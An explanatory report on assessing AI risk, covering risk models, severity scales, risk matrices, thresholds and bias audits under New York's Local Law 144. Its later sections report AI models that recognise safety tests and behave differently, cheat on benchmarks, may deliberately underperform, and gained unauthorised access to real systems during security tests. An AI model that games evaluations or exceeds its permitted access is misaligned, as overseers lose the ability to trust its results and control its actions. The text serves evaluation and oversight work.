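A figure like $46.2 million is the product of four opinions, though it looks like a measurement. Some participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that detailed models are worthwhile when the data are so poor. They warned that the detail may create a "false sense of accuracy", because the results can change greatly with assumptions that have little evidence behind them. Wisakanto and colleagues make a similar argument for using bands.

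SaferAI replies that vague words are worse than numerical estimates. Two experts may agree that AI will "significantly" increase cyberattacks even though one means a rise of 20% and the other a tenfold rise. If they write down numbers for each factor, they can see where they disagree. Numbers can also be checked against what happens. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the damage barely changes, the modelers have to look for the mistake.

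The evidence so far supports the claim about disagreement. Because SaferAI published separate estimates for each factor instead of only calling the risk "high", other researchers could see that the human and simulated experts differed mainly on quantities, and could correct one source of the difference. Lorenz and Fritz traced a consistent gap in the ransomware estimates to an ambiguous question. When they clarified it and reran their simulated panel, its answers were consistent with the human ones.

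There is less evidence that estimates will be corrected by what actually happens. The Active Site trial did show that forecasters had greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with AI. Checking predictions against real attacks is much harder because AI models, attackers' habits and companies' defences all change at once, so damage could rise for reasons that have little to do with the prediction.

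Reporting a range instead of a single number partly answers the objection about false precision. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an evaluator who puts the chance of inaccurate information at 25% to 50% rather than exactly 40%. But ranges can also be falsely precise. Lorenz and Fritz found that their panels' ranges missed the true score at least a fifth of the time.

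On balance, the numbers are worth publishing, because a company that refuses to estimate a risk still has to decide whether to release its model. But in the invented scenario, the company should report the result as "roughly $20 million to $100 million a year" and include the estimates behind it. Reporting $46.2 million without the inputs would overstate the estimate's precision and keep others from correcting it.

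### Missing scenarios, linked steps and validation

The workshop paper, whose writers include people who helped develop all three approaches, openly discusses the problems. One problem is missing scenarios, which lead Jackson and colleagues to suggest that many current estimates may be lower bounds. SaferAI's models lack the entry for unforeseen scenarios that Kaplan and Garrick proposed, and they assign zero probability to any route to success they don't include.

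Some published totals may be too high. SaferAI's cyber models assume that attackers can use all of an AI model's dangerous abilities without safeguards stopping them, and that no new defences are introduced. Both assumptions push the estimates up. A total could therefore be too high for the scenarios it includes and still leave out the most damaging attack.

Another difficulty is that most current risk models treat their factors as independent, even though an AI model that is good at one part of an attack is probably good at others. SaferAI partly accounts for this by tying factors to benchmark results and by asking experts to assume that the previous step succeeded. It doesn't model the likelihood that more people will attempt an attack once it becomes easier. Modelling every dependency soon becomes impractical, since five factors have 10 possible pairs and ten have 45.

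Errors can also be linked. If testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities, or if the model deliberately underperforms, every estimate that relies on the tests will be too low, and the errors will no longer cancel out. If all four errors in the invented scenario moved together, the 90% range would widen from $21–104 million to $9–234 million.

Simulated experts may add a shared error because they are built from the same kind of technology whose risks they estimate. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might also detect when they are part of an evaluation, which could make their estimates less reliable.

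Researchers usually validate a risk model by comparing its predictions with what happened. Insurers can check a flood model against records of floods, but the disasters that AI risk models describe haven't occurred, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Jackson and colleagues recommend testing the parts of a model that can be tested. If a model assumes that AI doubles novices' success at one step, researchers can run a trial of that step. SaferAI hopes to register its predictions before such trials begin, so that it can't adjust them afterwards.

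An assessor can also vary each input and see how much the result changes. If changing an input reverses the conclusion, the assessor needs better evidence for that input. Errors in inputs that hardly affect the result matter little. This test can't reveal a missing scenario, because it only varies what is already in the model.

Comparing models built by different teams can reveal more. Climate scientists already combine several models, and Jackson and colleagues expect AI risk assessment to need the same approach. Two models might estimate annual damage at $20 million and $200 million but both show that one safeguard would prevent more of it than another. That result would help a company choose between the safeguards, but it wouldn't help a regulator decide whether the risk exceeds a $100 million limit, because one estimate is below the limit and the other is above it.

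## Rating severity and comparing risk with a threshold

A $100 million limit on annual harm is only useful for harms with a dollar value. The same AI system might also kill people, leak medical records and help someone interfere with an election. To decide which of these harms matters most, or whether the total is acceptable, an assessor has to put them on one scale, which always involves judging how bad one harm is compared with another.

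### Putting unlike harms on one scale

The simplest scale is a set of ordered levels, with examples from several kinds of harm at each level. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* used five levels and ten kinds of harm, including these four:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | A contained leak of basic data | Slight irregularities |
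| 2. Minor | Severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to 1,000 people identifiable | Election interference |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people identifiable | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people affected | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state | Global collapse of democracy |

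Harms in the same row are rated equally severe, so election interference counts the same as losing $10,000. In the bottom row, a million deaths count the same as a loss of $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The researchers acknowledge that the examples at each level may not be equivalent.

Another approach is to convert all harms into money. For 2025, the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value of preventing one death at $14.2 million. Such figures are based on what people will pay to reduce their risk of death slightly. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. At that value, a $100 billion loss is equivalent to about 7,000 deaths.

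How much people will pay depends on their income, so an agency has to decide whether to use one value for everyone. It might also use different values for different ages. The US product safety agency adopted guidance in 2024 that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, then withdrew it in February 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*.

Counting deaths avoids putting a price on life, but it ignores injuries and treats a death at 90 like a death at 9. Healthy years lost is a measure that includes both illness and age:

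$$\text{healthy years lost} = \text{years lost to early death} + (\text{years with a condition} \times \text{weight})$$

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a condition as bad as death. Someone has to choose it, and the choice can have uncomfortable results. For example, if a disability has a weight of 0.2, extending the life of someone with that disability by a year counts as a gain of only 0.8 years.

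The choice of scale can reverse a ranking, as in these three invented harms from chatbots:

| Harm | Deaths | Money | Healthy years lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people aged 75 die, each losing 10 years | 10 | $142 million | 100 |
| Three people aged 30 die, each losing 50 years | 3 | $43 million | 150 |
| 1,000 people are depressed for two years (weight 0.2), at a cost of $20,000 each | 0 | $20 million | 400 |

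The deaths of the older people are the worst harm by the first two measures and the least bad by the third, so an assessor who reports only one measure has made a moral choice that readers may not notice.

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) defend ordered severity levels by arguing that precise scores for AI harms are often arbitrary. But choosing a level also takes judgement, and the paper cites a finding that editors of the AI Incident Database often rate the severity of the same incident differently because information about it is incomplete.

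### How a risk matrix can reverse a ranking

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a rating, and the assessor deals first with the risks in the highest-rated cells. Here is a small one with cut-offs at 10% and $10 million:

| | Loss of up to $10 million | Loss of more than $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chance above 10% | Medium | High |
| Chance of 10% or less | Low | Medium |

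On this grid, an 11% chance of losing $11 million is a high risk, while a 9% chance of losing $90 million is a medium one. Yet the expected loss is $1.21 million for the high risk and $8.1 million for the medium one, nearly seven times as much. The rating depends only on which side of each cut-off a risk falls, so a $90 million loss is treated the same as an $11 million loss.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that such errors come from the structure of the matrix. He found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, in some cases less than 10%. Very different risks can fall in the same cell, and two people can give the same risk opposite ratings because they interpret the categories differently.

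*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox and colleagues in which a US military risk matrix gives the lower rating to the machine that spills more fuel. One machine spills an ounce five times an hour, which adds up to 52.5 pounds a week, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both count as frequent, but the small spills are "negligible" in severity, which makes them a medium risk, while the large one is at least "marginal", which makes it a high risk.

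Cox also found that a matrix can rank risks less accurately than a coin toss when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. Suppose frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1 with a cut-off at 0.5, and the two always add up to 0.75. A risk with a frequency of 0.65 and a severity of 0.10 is rated medium because one value is above the cut-off, and its size (frequency times severity) is 0.065. A risk with values of 0.45 and 0.30 is rated low because both are below the cut-off, but its size is 0.135. Under these assumptions every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so a manager would do better by reversing the ratings.

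Multiplying a risk's likelihood level by its severity level doesn't help to compare risks, though *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) suggests doing this for AI. In its example, likelihood level 1 is a chance below 1% and level 5 is a chance above 90%, while severity level 1 is a mild inconvenience and level 5 is a death or damage above $10 million. A near-certain inconvenience (5 × 1) therefore gets the same score as a small chance of killing someone (1 × 5). The level numbers only show order, and Krisper points out that multiplying them has no defined meaning.

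### Why safety engineers still use matrices

Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, tested Cox's criticism on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. Severe infections were much rarer than mild ones, which is the pattern in which Cox expected matrices to misrank risks. The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, but the matrix never placed an infection in a higher category than one that posed a greater risk. The researchers had to invent data points to produce such an error. They concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them.

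Their "true" risks also depend on a judgement, because they scored HIV as 10,000 times as severe as TT virus, a common infection they rated very low in severity. With those scores, TT virus came out as 30 times as large a risk as HIV. Many people would trust that calculation less than the matrix, which rated both risks as low.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* recommends using a matrix early in a project as a "coarse sift" to find the risks that need detailed study. A matrix can also help a team decide which risks need a senior manager's approval. The guidance warns against using one to check whether a system meets a numerical target, or as the only method for assessing complex or severe risks. A team can lower a rating by dividing one accident into several. On the grid above, a 12% chance of a $50 million loss is a high risk. If the team lists two causes with a 6% chance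 each, it has two medium risks instead.

Better design removes some of the errors. If each level is ten times the one below it, adding a risk's likelihood and severity levels has the same effect as multiplying the likelihood and severity themselves. Each cell then covers a hundredfold range, so two risks whose totals differ by one may still be ranked in the wrong order, but a difference of two or more rules this out. Many matrices lack even basic consistency. According to the Journal of Petroleum Technology, most of the papers in one review used colours illogically, with some red cells less risky than some yellow ones.

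*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) strongly recommends risk matrices to AI companies because the matrices are easy to use and allow comparisons between different types of risk. A matrix is reasonable for quickly sorting a list of 50 possible harms. But a company that has already estimated a 9% chance of losing $90 million should use those figures, because putting them into a matrix only loses information.

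### Equal averages and different worst cases

Expected harm can also hide the worst case, as Kaplan and Garrick warned. Suppose two AI systems each cause an average of ten deaths a year. One causes ten accidents a year that each kill one person. The other has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 10,000. The difference appears in the kind of curve they preferred:

| Deaths in one accident | Frequent small accidents | Rare disaster |
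|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 10 per year | 0.001 per year |
| 2 or more | 0 | 0.001 per year |
| 10,000 or more | 0 | 0.001 per year |

A regulator can set a limit for the whole curve. If *F* is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least *N* people, the limit might be:

$$F \le \frac{10}{N^a}$$

With *a* equal to 1, both systems just meet the limit. With *a* equal to 2, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be 100 times as rare. The system with small accidents still meets the limit, but the other exceeds it by a factor of 10,000.

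The value of *a* expresses how much worse it is for 10,000 people to die together than separately. A higher value makes sense if a disaster would overwhelm hospitals or destabilise a government. The objection to a higher value is that society would spend more to prevent a death in a disaster than to prevent an ordinary death, although the loss to each victim is the same.

### What 272 experts expect by 2030

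The Delphi study took its 24 categories of risk from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks. Between September and November 2025, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five severity levels for each risk they knew about, according to how likely they thought each level was by 2030. They did this once assuming that companies and governments add no new protections against AI risks, and again assuming that these groups make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts".

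Without new protections, the experts put the average chance of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. These five had the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) |
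| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) |

With pragmatic protections, the chance fell to 12% for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. Five risks, including environmental harm and unemployment, stayed above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

"Catastrophe" here means any outcome in the bottom row of the severity scale, so $100 billion in losses is enough even if nobody dies. The researchers first set the threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that in a year. A reader who takes "catastrophe" to mean a million deaths will think the experts predicted something much worse than they did.

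The 18 figures also shouldn't be combined as if they were independent, which would give at least an 85% chance of one or more catastrophes. The categories overlap, so a biological weapon designed with AI could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and the experts weren't asked for a combined probability. If all the estimates reflect the same few events, the experts' answers would be consistent with a combined chance of about 21.5%.

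The experts specialise in AI risks and don't have a record of accurate forecasts. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk, and some of the experts had nominated themselves. Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower probabilities, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but one tournament counted only disasters that kill around 800 million people, so the gap doesn't show how far off the experts' figures are, if they are off at all.

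The study is good evidence that many specialists consider catastrophe from AI a serious possibility within a few years. It can't support a precise ranking, because the top five severity scores differ by only 0.05 and are averages of ordered levels. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Priority Risk View* plots the risks as points instead of sorting them into cells, which avoids the problem of cut-offs. But both axes come from the same answers, so a risk that is high on one will usually be high on the other.

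A company also cannot use these figures to decide whether to release a model, since the experts rated AI as a whole rather than individual models. The researchers argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many safety frameworks, but that depends on where the frameworks' limits come from.

### Where thresholds come from

In aviation, regulators allow each type of catastrophic system failure about once per billion flight hours. They reached this number by starting from the past record of roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, about a tenth of them due to failures in the aircraft's systems. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

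$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

The aviation threshold reflects a value judgement that new aircraft should be no more dangerous than old ones. A manufacturer would need three billion flight hours without a failure to prove compliance by flying, according to the rule of three, so it relies on fault trees and component tests instead. Advanced AI has no long safety record from which to derive a similar threshold.

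A company that has met a fixed limit has no reason under that limit to reduce risk further. British safety law therefore also requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means adding a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. Suppose a filter costs $50 million and prevents two deaths each year. If preventing a death is valued at $14.2 million, the benefit is $28.4 million. The filter would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test, but a company would have to install it if the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate only at three times the benefit. The UK regulator also treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public as generally intolerable, whatever it would cost to reduce.

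AI developers mostly use capability thresholds, which specify what a model can do rather than how much harm it is likely to cause. For example, OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has a "High" threshold for models that could meaningfully help people with basic technical training create known biological or chemical threats. A model that reaches this threshold needs stronger safeguards before release.

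A developer with a risk model can derive a capability threshold from a limit on harm. Suppose the limit is $10 million a year in added damage from cyberattacks. Experts estimate that a model able to do the third of five benchmark tasks would add $6 million, and one able to do the fourth would add $14 million. The developer sets its threshold at the fourth task. Testers can check directly whether a model can do that task, but if the number of attackers doubles, a model that can do only the third may already exceed the limit on harm.

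*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo based on an expert meeting in Oxford, recommends basing tiers on the likelihood and severity of harm wherever estimates are possible. Capability tests are simpler and avoid uncertain forecasts, but they don't show how much harm would follow if safeguards failed. The memo suggests using detailed scenarios where estimates are too uncertain to use, such as for the severity of losing control of an AI system.

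### What the EU Code requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it agree to estimate the probability and severity of each "systemic" risk. They may express the result as a probability distribution, a single word such as "moderate", or a matrix entry such as "unlikely" and "high impact".

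Providers must also define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and explain why their criteria keep risk acceptable. When they compare a model with the tiers, they must leave a safety margin for errors, such as tests that underestimate its abilities. If the risk isn't acceptable, they can't go ahead until they have added safeguards and repeated the assessment, and they may have to withdraw a model already on the market. Before release, they send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and describes what would make that justification invalid.

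The Code doesn't set the acceptable level of risk. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose it themselves but must do so in advance, so they can't relax it just before a release. Two companies could therefore follow the Code and accept very different risks. Caputo and colleagues add that the public bears the combined risk from all companies. If ten companies each accept an independent 1% chance of a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.6%.

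Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test models and fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Regulators can therefore challenge a weak justification, but without an official risk limit they would have to argue about each company's reasoning.

### Whether benefits can offset harm to other people

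Suppose a medical chatbot saves 100 of its users a year and kills ten others through bad advice. If nobody can tell beforehand which users will be harmed, each user has a better chance of surviving with the chatbot, and an informed person could reasonably choose to use it. Now suppose an AI model helps researchers develop drugs that save 100 people a year, but also helps attackers kill an average of ten people who get none of those drugs. The net benefit is still 90 lives, but the ten victims didn't agree to the risk and gained nothing from it.

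The case for allowing such trade-offs is that refusing them also harms people. If a regulator blocks the model, 100 patients who would have lived will die, and they didn't consent to that either. A rule against imposing any risk on strangers would also ban cars and most factories.

One objection to adding up lives is that it treats harm to the victims as justified by the help other people receive. A practical objection is that a developer has a reason to overestimate the benefits, because it earns money from a release while strangers bear much of the risk. The Delphi experts rated AI users and the public as the most vulnerable to AI risks, and developers and governments as the most responsible for addressing them. Caputo and colleagues think benefits should count, but warn that they are still too hard to estimate for a reliable comparison. Compensation can make a trade-off fairer when the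 harm is a financial loss, but it can't help someone who has died, and few companies could pay for a $100 billion disaster.

The British approach suggests a workable compromise of limiting the risk that any person may face and weighing benefits only below that limit. A developer could then cite new drugs as a reason to accept a small risk to the public, but not a large one. An individual limit doesn't rule out rare disasters, because a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing everyone in a country would fall within a limit of 1 in 10,000 per person. Regulators would need a separate limit on the frequency of large disasters, like the one for the curve above. Caputo and colleagues call the choice of acceptable risk an important political question, and say that without regulation, AI companies make that choice.

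## Checking whether a finished assessment can be trusted

A company that sets its own risk limit often also writes, or pays for, the assessment that puts its product below that limit. Regulators, customers and journalists can rarely redo the assessment, but they can check it. The order of the checks matters, because there is little point in studying a number's error margin if the number is irrelevant to the claim.

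| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Does the evidence match the claim? | The summary is about harm, but the data are about something else |
| Is the baseline stated? | The product is "safer" or "fairer", with no comparison |
| Did the assessors fix the scope and metric in advance? | An odd period or cut-off, with no reason given |
| Do they report uncertainty? | A single figure, with no range and no count of missing data |
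| Did they test the version in use? | No version number or test date |
| Could someone else repeat the work? | Percentages without counts, or no description of the method |

New York City's Local Law 144 is a good test case because the yearly bias audits it requires are public. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined all the audits its researchers could find from July 2023, when the law took effect, to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports.

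### Claims that go beyond the evidence

A reviewer can start by writing down the assessment's main claim and listing the data that bear on it. One vendor in New York wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features. The public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Even a complete audit couldn't have supported the claim, because the audit law covers only race and sex, and a tool can also be biased against older or disabled people.

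Some audits used no data from real applicants. The law allows "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16% of the reports used it. In some cases, the auditor gave fake applicants random scores, which come out roughly equal for every group regardless of how the tool scores real people.

Redoing the arithmetic can also reveal problems. Gerchick and colleagues found selection rates that didn't match the counts in the same table. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which can't happen if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group, as the law requires. Most of these cases came from different readings of which groups to include in the comparison, but they still make audits hard to compare.

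An employer and a critic can also quote accurate summaries that give opposite impressions. An earlier study by Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios in 13 reports, and 96% of them were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. The samples differ, but the figures are compatible. Each report in the earlier study had about 30 ratios, and if 4% are below 0.8, that is about one low ratio per report.

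### No baseline

Local Law 144's ratios compare groups with each other, but the law doesn't require an employer to publish a baseline showing how the same groups fared before it bought the tool. An audit can therefore follow every rule without showing whether the tool made hiring more or less equal. A New York audit of the AI at Jobindex would contain the AI's ratio of 0.699, but not the 0.813 for recruiters alone.

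New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) now requires a broader study and public report on how algorithmic and automated hiring tools affect employees. That study will also need a baseline to show what the tools changed.

### Choices made after seeing the results

An assessor who tries several reasonable analyses can publish the most flattering one. Suppose five analyses each have a 50% chance of giving an impact ratio above 0.8. If they are independent, the chance that at least one will is about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵). Analyses of the same data tend to give similar results, so the real chance would be lower, but still higher than the 50% for an assessor who committed to one analysis.

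The best protection against picking a favourable result is a dated plan that names the groups, the period, the cut-off and the metric. Without one, a reviewer can only look for unexplained choices. New York's auditors can choose whether to pool data from several employers and which months to cover. Gerchick and colleagues found both a 2023 and a 2024 report in 13 cases. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the earlier period, some used newer data, and some mixed the two. This doesn't prove that anyone picked a favourable result, but employers and auditors often posted the new audit at the same web address as the old one, which erased the evidence a reviewer would need to check.

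### What missing data can hide

Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and auditors leave them out of the calculation. If *x* people are missing, a group's true selection rate could be anywhere in this range:

$$\frac{\text{selected}}{\text{applicants} + x} \le \text{selection rate} \le \frac{\text{selected} + x}{\text{applicants} + x}$$

Suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 applicants from group A and 45 of 100 from group B, giving group B an impact ratio of 0.90. Another 50 applicants didn't state their group. If all 50 belong to group B and the tool rejected them, group B's rate is 45 out of 150, or 30%, and its ratio falls to 0.60. If the tool instead selected all 50, group B's rate is 63%, and group A is the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.79.

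In New York, 83% of audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants, and several lacked it for more people than they included. Where an audit gave the number of missing people, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the possible range for each ratio. In the worst case, where all the missing people belong to the group whose ratio is being calculated, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If the missing people are spread across groups in the same way as everyone else, the share falls to 28%. A ratio above 0.8 can therefore be weak reassurance, though neither percentage measures how many tools put a group at a disadvantage.

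The law requires auditors to report only how many people are missing from the calculation. With almost no extra work, an auditor could narrow the range by also reporting how many of those people the tool selected.

### Audits that never appear

Entire audits can be missing too, because employers judge for themselves whether the law applies. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgement. An employer can therefore decide that its recruiters give the tool's score and the interview equal weight, and publish no audit.

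Gerchick and colleagues found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report found that more than 98% of them use software to track applicants. The gap doesn't show how many employers are breaking the law, since some of that software makes no decisions and some employers are probably right that they are exempt. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is exempt or breaking the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

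The published audits probably show better results than audits of all the tools in use would, because an employer that has privately seen a bad ratio has the most to gain from deciding that it is exempt. The city's oversight of its own AI has a similar weakness. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that a state audit criticised the city for relying on agencies to report which AI tools they use.

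### When results expire

Local Law 144 lets an employer use a tool for a year after its audit, but a vendor could retrain the tool the day after the audit. Without version numbers, Gerchick and colleagues couldn't tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had changed. In 86% of audits they couldn't find when the tool was first used, and in 62% they couldn't find the type of job it was used for.

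Pooling data from different employers makes the mismatch worse. Employers set different cut-offs for the same tool, yet an employer can rely on an audit that includes little or none of its own data. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington each posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue, and the results probably came from the same underlying analyses.

Results for chatbots and other general-purpose models go out of date in the same way. A test of GPT-4o from March 2025, for example, would not have described the product after an update that April made it overly flattering. Results can also go out of date when a new group of people starts using the product. An assessment based on adults who ask for help with work would be a poor guide once teenagers start asking the same chatbot about dieting.

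Safeguards also change. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a UK government announcement, testers needed minutes to find a general way around one model's safety rules, but several hours for a next-generation model. That is roughly a 40-fold improvement, so the older result would make the newer model look far too easy to misuse. A result can also make a model look too hard to misuse if someone later posts a working method online.

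Reviewers should check whether the safeguards were on during testing. Anthropic explains in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it normally runs cybersecurity tests on its models without the safeguards that users encounter. This is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the results may overstate the danger of the product.

An expiry date alone is weak protection. A better assessment also lists the changes that would make it invalid, such as retraining, a new cut-off or a new group of users. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar provision for developers.

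### Models that recognise tests

Even a test of the right version can mislead if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in one test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two models from other developers, Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, can also tell when they are being evaluated.

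A model that considers the possibility that it is being tested doesn't necessarily change its behaviour. But suppose a model always behaved well when it suspected a test, and it suspected 96% of them. If it passed 1,000 tests without a failure, only about 40 would show how it behaves in real use. The upper bound on its failure rate, by the rule of three, would then be about 7% instead of 0.3%.

The distortion can go in either direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied how six models respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model what the test measured changed the results significantly, and a correct description moved them in the opposite direction from an incorrect one. Telling it only that it was in a test made no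 significant difference.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect from a single line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 barely moved (57% to 53%). These results are tentative and come from a couple of days' work. They don't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line also hints at what the test measures.

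A reviewer needs to know how much an assessment's results change when the model recognizes that it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 leaves this out. Anthropic reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, but says little about whether that awareness made its behavior better or worse. A developer can estimate the effect by running the same scenario with and without obvious signs of a test, then comparing the model's behavior in both versions with its behavior in real use.

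In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model thinks the situation is simulated. That seems right for deciding what to fix, although Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that failure rates can be higher in tests than in real use.

### Repeating the work

The most demanding check is to have someone else repeat the assessment. In New York, the enforcement agency, DCWP, reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The State Comptroller's office, which audits public bodies, then reviewed the same audits. In December 2025, it reported at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper.

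According to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether employers had posted the results properly. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, a firm that conducts such bias audits itself. Nobody has confirmed all 17 violations, and one company could account for several, so we can't infer from them what share of employers break the law. They do show that DCWP's finding of one problem was unreliable. The Comptroller's staff found that the agency hadn't followed its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

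DCWP relies mostly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaints system by calling the city's helpline. Three quarters of the calls never reached DCWP, and one caller was told to complain to the employer. DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but it would see little evidence if most complaints never reached it.

The agency agreed to adopt 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why complaints are so rare, to set up ways of finding violations that no one has complained about, or to investigate all of the potential violations the Comptroller identified. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they can't deter employers who don't expect anyone to check whether they comply.

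A second search can also find something that a much larger first one missed. Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts of security tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. While assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside evaluation group, the company found a batch that the scan had missed, containing a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

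### Developers and outside evaluators

Developers and outsiders tend to assess different harms. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined 186 developer reports published at a model's release and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They looked for seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who prepare data or moderate content.

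The developers' reports were sparse and often superficial, and their coverage of bias and environmental impact was declining. Outside papers covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more broadly and more rigorously. They may have been more rigorous partly because Reuel and colleagues included outside papers only if they were peer-reviewed.

Some harms get little attention from either developers or outside evaluators. For example, only developers can authoritatively report how they treat data workers, and interviews showed that they give such disclosures low priority unless these help to sell the product or the law requires them. Reuel and colleagues also excluded effects on inequality, trust and the concentration of power from their count, because these depend on how people use a model. They conclude that current practice leaves major gaps in assessing effects on society.

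Outside reviewers are less likely to have a conflict of interest, but they may not get the data they need, as the auditors in Barcelona found. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes that outsiders interview everyone involved with a system and examine its data and results. The researchers tried this on a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and found problems specific to each. They don't claim to have shown that a better process leads to better outcomes.

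Companies have some good reasons to restrict access. Job applications contain personal data, and detailed tests of dangerous skills could help an attacker. Outside review also takes a lot of time. Gerchick's team spent hundreds of hours finding and processing audits that the law requires employers to post conspicuously.

These reasons justify limits on who sees the raw records, but they rarely justify withholding total counts, dates, version numbers and methods, which take little effort to publish. A reviewer can examine the records under a confidentiality agreement, work on the company's own computers and publish only the conclusions, though this does little good if the company can block an unfavourable conclusion. For a low-stakes tool, the reviewer can repeat a random sample of the tests, or the one test on which the decision depends, because repeating them all would be wasteful.

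### Reviewing a claim of "no evidence of harm"

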